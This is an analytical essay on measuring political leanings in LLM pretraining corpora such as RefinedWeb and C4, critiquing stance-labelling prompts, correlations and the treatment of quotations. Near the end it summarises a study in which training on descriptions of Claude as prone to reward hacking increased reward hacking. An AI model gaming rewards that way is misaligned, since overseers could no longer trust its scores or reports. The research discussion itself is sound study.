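A left or right label doesn't show which policies a document favours, so a second program labels each political document's stance on eight issues. To test the program, a master's student and one of the researchers labelled the same 200 documents from Dolma on every issue, and the researcher settled their disagreements. Agreement between them varied by issue, and the researchers consider it good for such a subjective task.

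Most of the 200 documents took no position on any given issue. The number that did ranged from 26 for restricting migration to 68 for liberal economic policy, so the accuracy figures for single issues depend on few documents. Qwen3.6, one of two models tested, had an average precision of 0.77 and an average recall of 0.88. When most documents are neutral, precision lower than recall usually means that a model is labelling some neutral documents as taking a side. Qwen3.6 did worst on law and order, with a precision of 0.69.

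For each issue, the score for a corpus is:

score = (support − oppose) ÷ (support + oppose)

A score of 1 means that every document with a stance supports the policy, and −1 means that they all oppose it. Neutral documents don't count, so the 100 documents about the car ban would score 1, although the averaging method gave them only 60%.

The published table of counts is headed with the names of the older OLMo 2 datasets, so it can't supply scores for OLMo 3. RefinedWeb is the same corpus in both versions. For restricting migration, 234 of its sampled documents support the policy and 280 oppose it:

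(234 − 280) ÷ (234 + 280) = −46 ÷ 514 = −0.09

The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Policy | Side that supports it | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (such as minority rights) | Left | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | Left | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
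| Restricting migration | Right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | Right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | Right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

RefinedWeb leans left on all eight issues, but by very different amounts. Documents that support environmental protection outnumber those that oppose it by nearly four to one, while documents about migration are almost evenly split.

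### What a correlation over eight issues shows

Ceron and colleagues asked the models about the same eight issues and compared each model's answers with the scores for its training data. The average correlation was 0.88. It was 0.92 between OLMo's base model and its main pretraining corpus, and 0.88 between Falcon and RefinedWeb. For Pythia and the Pile it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, and Pythia gave many invalid answers.

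With only eight issues, even a strong correlation is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

The wording of the issues is also a problem. The left supports four of the policies and the right supports the other four, so any left-leaning corpus or model will tend to have four positive scores and four negative ones. If we assign exactly 1 to each left-wing policy and −1 to each right-wing one, without training a model, these scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores in the table, slightly higher than Falcon's.

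Much of the 0.88 could therefore mean only that the models and the corpora both lean left, which is still a finding, but a weaker one than such a high figure would normally indicate. A stricter test would reverse the signs of the four right-wing policies, so that a positive score always meant "left", and then check whether a model leans furthest left on the same policies as its corpus. The results on law and order hint that it might, because Ceron and colleagues found weak stances on it in both the models and most of the data.

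Linking a model to its own corpus is also hard. The scores of the four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and RefinedWeb's correlation with Dolma 3 is 0.956. If Falcon's correlation with RefinedWeb is 0.88, its correlation with Dolma 3 must therefore be at least 0.70, even though Falcon never trained on Dolma 3. The researchers chose models whose training data do not overlap, but the datasets were too similar for this to separate them.

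Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish cause, but they show that the direction of OLMo's stances is the same before and after post-training, so post-training alone is unlikely to have produced the leaning. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo and its post-training data, but one of the two datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 court cases, and the other for only 10.

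### Fifteen topics in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 politically sensitive topics in C4. A language model labelled the text from the standpoints of several invented people. This is a sensible precaution against one model's bias, but labels produced under different personas may still share the same errors. If the model labels a quotation as the writer's own view, giving it a different political outlook won't necessarily correct the mistake.

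The study found that C4 leaned left and tended to support the causes examined, most strongly gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights. Text on economic topics was fairly balanced. The researchers used equivalence tests, which can show that a difference is small enough to ignore.

This fits what Ceron and colleagues found on social issues but not on the economy. In RefinedWeb, nearly three quarters of the documents with a stance opposed liberal economic policy. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, so the choice of topics and labels may explain more of the difference than the text does. Someone can support lower taxes for small shops and oppose the sale of public railways, so a study that covered only the taxes would get a different result from one that covered only the railways.

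*From Data to Model in Bias* also compares the political leanings in C4 with models' answers and tests the effect of further training. It concludes that political bias in web text can pass into a model's output. The further training is useful because it changes the text the model is trained on, which comparing existing models and corpora cannot do.

### What these labels separate

In their published stance prompt, Ceron and colleagues ask whether a text expresses a position and, if so, which side its "overall thrust" supports. A text that balances conflicting positions is labelled "neutral". The prompt doesn't mention quoted speech or fiction. The next table gives the labels it would probably produce for some invented documents about the car ban.

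| Document | Author's stance | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's blog post in favour | For | Support |
| Letter that states the case for a ban and rejects it | Against | Oppose |
| News story that quotes both sides equally | Neutral | Neutral |
| Interview in which only Maria Holt speaks, in favour | Neutral | Support |
| Chapter of a novel in which Ines argues for a ban | Unknown | Support or neutral |

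The letter should get the right label, although in a frequency count it would be counted for the side its author opposes. The interview and the novel remain difficult to label because the view of someone other than the author dominates each document.

The prompt alone doesn't show how such cases are labelled. The people who labelled the 200 test documents worked from separate written guidelines, which Ceron and colleagues have put online. If the labellers were told to set quoted views aside, the accuracy figures already include the model's mistakes on quotations, provided the 200 documents contain enough quotations. If they were told to judge the general impression, they and the model may both label Holt's interview "support", and their agreement would be no evidence of the journalist's own view.

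The sample document that Xu and colleagues print is a long article about Barack Obama's record on guns. It reports that he once endorsed a ban on handguns, that he later said he supported the right to own them, and that a gun owners' organisation refused to join talks with his administration. The writer rarely argues for a side. A single rating from 1 to 5 has to cover the views of Obama at both times, his opponents and the writer, and the instructions don't specify which to rate.

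The prompt for left and right leanings could also mislabel texts because it lists partisan terms as cues, including "death tax" and "pro-life" for the right, and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" for the left. A left-wing columnist who complains about "what Republicans like to call the death tax" mentions a right-wing term without adopting it. "Estate tax" is also the ordinary legal name of an American tax, so an accountant's guide to it could repeat a left-wing cue throughout without taking a political side. The prompt's criteria also include political positions and one-sided coverage, which should prevent many of these mistakes.

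Some of the documents labelled with a political leaning also seem to be fiction. Ceron and colleagues grouped them by topic and listed each group's typical words. One group's list includes "scene", "dialogue", "int", "eyes" and "voice", and the names Jane, Sam and Aaron. "Int" is the standard screenplay abbreviation for an interior scene. This group is one of the 20 most common among both the left-leaning and the right-leaning documents in OLMo's example conversations. Another group's list includes "narrative", "story", "film" and "fictional", as well as "user", "request" and "assistant", which suggests that people were asking a model to write stories.

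This may matter less in the four pretraining corpora, since the topic group that looks like screenplays is not among the most common in any of them. Most fiction is probably labelled "neutral". In a sample of 30,000 neutral documents from all six datasets, two topic groups that look like fiction contained 1,945 documents, or about 6%. Word lists are only a rough guide to what a group contains, so someone would have to read the documents to be sure.

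Quotations could affect the figures for left- and right-leaning documents differently. In the main pretraining data for OLMo 2, the largest news outlets supplied 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones, while the largest blogs supplied 12% and 17%. Bloggers usually write in their own voice, while reporters mostly relay what other people say. If a corpus had twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, but only 50% of the left-leaning ones endorsed the view they contained, compared with 80% of the right-leaning ones, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning endorsements would be 2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. These shares are invented, but the published labels don't rule them out.

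### When document-level labels are good enough

Labelling every source in every document would be slow and expensive, and for some purposes it would not affect the results. If reports and stories make up the same proportion of the labelled documents on each issue, and split evenly between the two sides, they shrink every score towards zero by that proportion, such as a third if they are a third of the documents. The order of the issues and the scores' correlation with a model's answers would stay the same.

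Editors also tend to choose whom they quote. An outlet that interviews only supporters of a car ban presents one side, even if each article is written neutrally. Someone measuring which views a reader of the corpus would mostly encounter could reasonably count those interviews as support for the ban.

The number of wrong labels needed to reverse a conclusion depends on the issue. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents support environmental protection and 217 oppose it. Opponents would outnumber supporters only if at least 623 of the 839, about three quarters, were not endorsements, which is hard to believe. On migration, the result would reverse if only 47 of the 280 opposing documents, or one in six, were neutral reports. An ordinary amount of confusion between reporting and endorsing could produce that many errors.

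The labels are therefore good enough to show that these corpora contain more left-wing than right-wing text about the environment, but not to show which side has more endorsements on migration. Hand-labelling a sample of the 514 migration documents would help settle that.

### Choosing what to compare a model with

Whether these mixed labels are a fault depends on the research question. To test whether a model shares people's preferences, we need either a good survey or views that real people endorse or are reliably reported to hold, with each person counted once.

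To predict how a model will behave, it makes more sense to count quotations and dialogue as well as the author's opinions, since the model trains on all of them. A model could learn to argue for a car ban from a corpus that contains no endorsements of one, if enough characters and interviewees in the corpus argued for it. For this purpose, a document-level label that includes quotations may work better than a label for the author's stance alone. The correlations that Ceron and colleagues report are more useful as tests of such predictions than as evidence of what the public wants.

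Even if all text counts, different modes may have different effects. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested the effect of descriptions. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers had a language model write one set of documents that described Anthropic's assistant Claude as prone to reward hacking and another that said Claude never did it. The documents contained no demonstrations to copy. Models trained further on the first set did more reward hacking, while the second set reduced it or made no difference. Additional training of the kind developers normally use removed the most serious cases.

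So describing a behaviour can encourage it, even when nobody in the text recommends it. But those documents presented their claims as true, and an earlier experiment suggests that a model can learn to respond differently to claims marked as doubtful. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained models on definitions marked with meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that helped the model answer questions correctly, and another marked definitions that did not. In later training, the models made more use of new definitions with the first tag.

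The tags were much more consistent than anything on the web, where "they claim" may introduce a truth or a falsehood, so it is uncertain how much a model discounts an ordinary rebuttal or a line of dialogue. Researchers could measure this by training copies of a model on texts that differ only in mode. For example, they could train one copy on 10,000 blog posts that endorse a car ban and another on 10,000 neutral reports of other people's support for the ban, then ask both what a city should do about its traffic.
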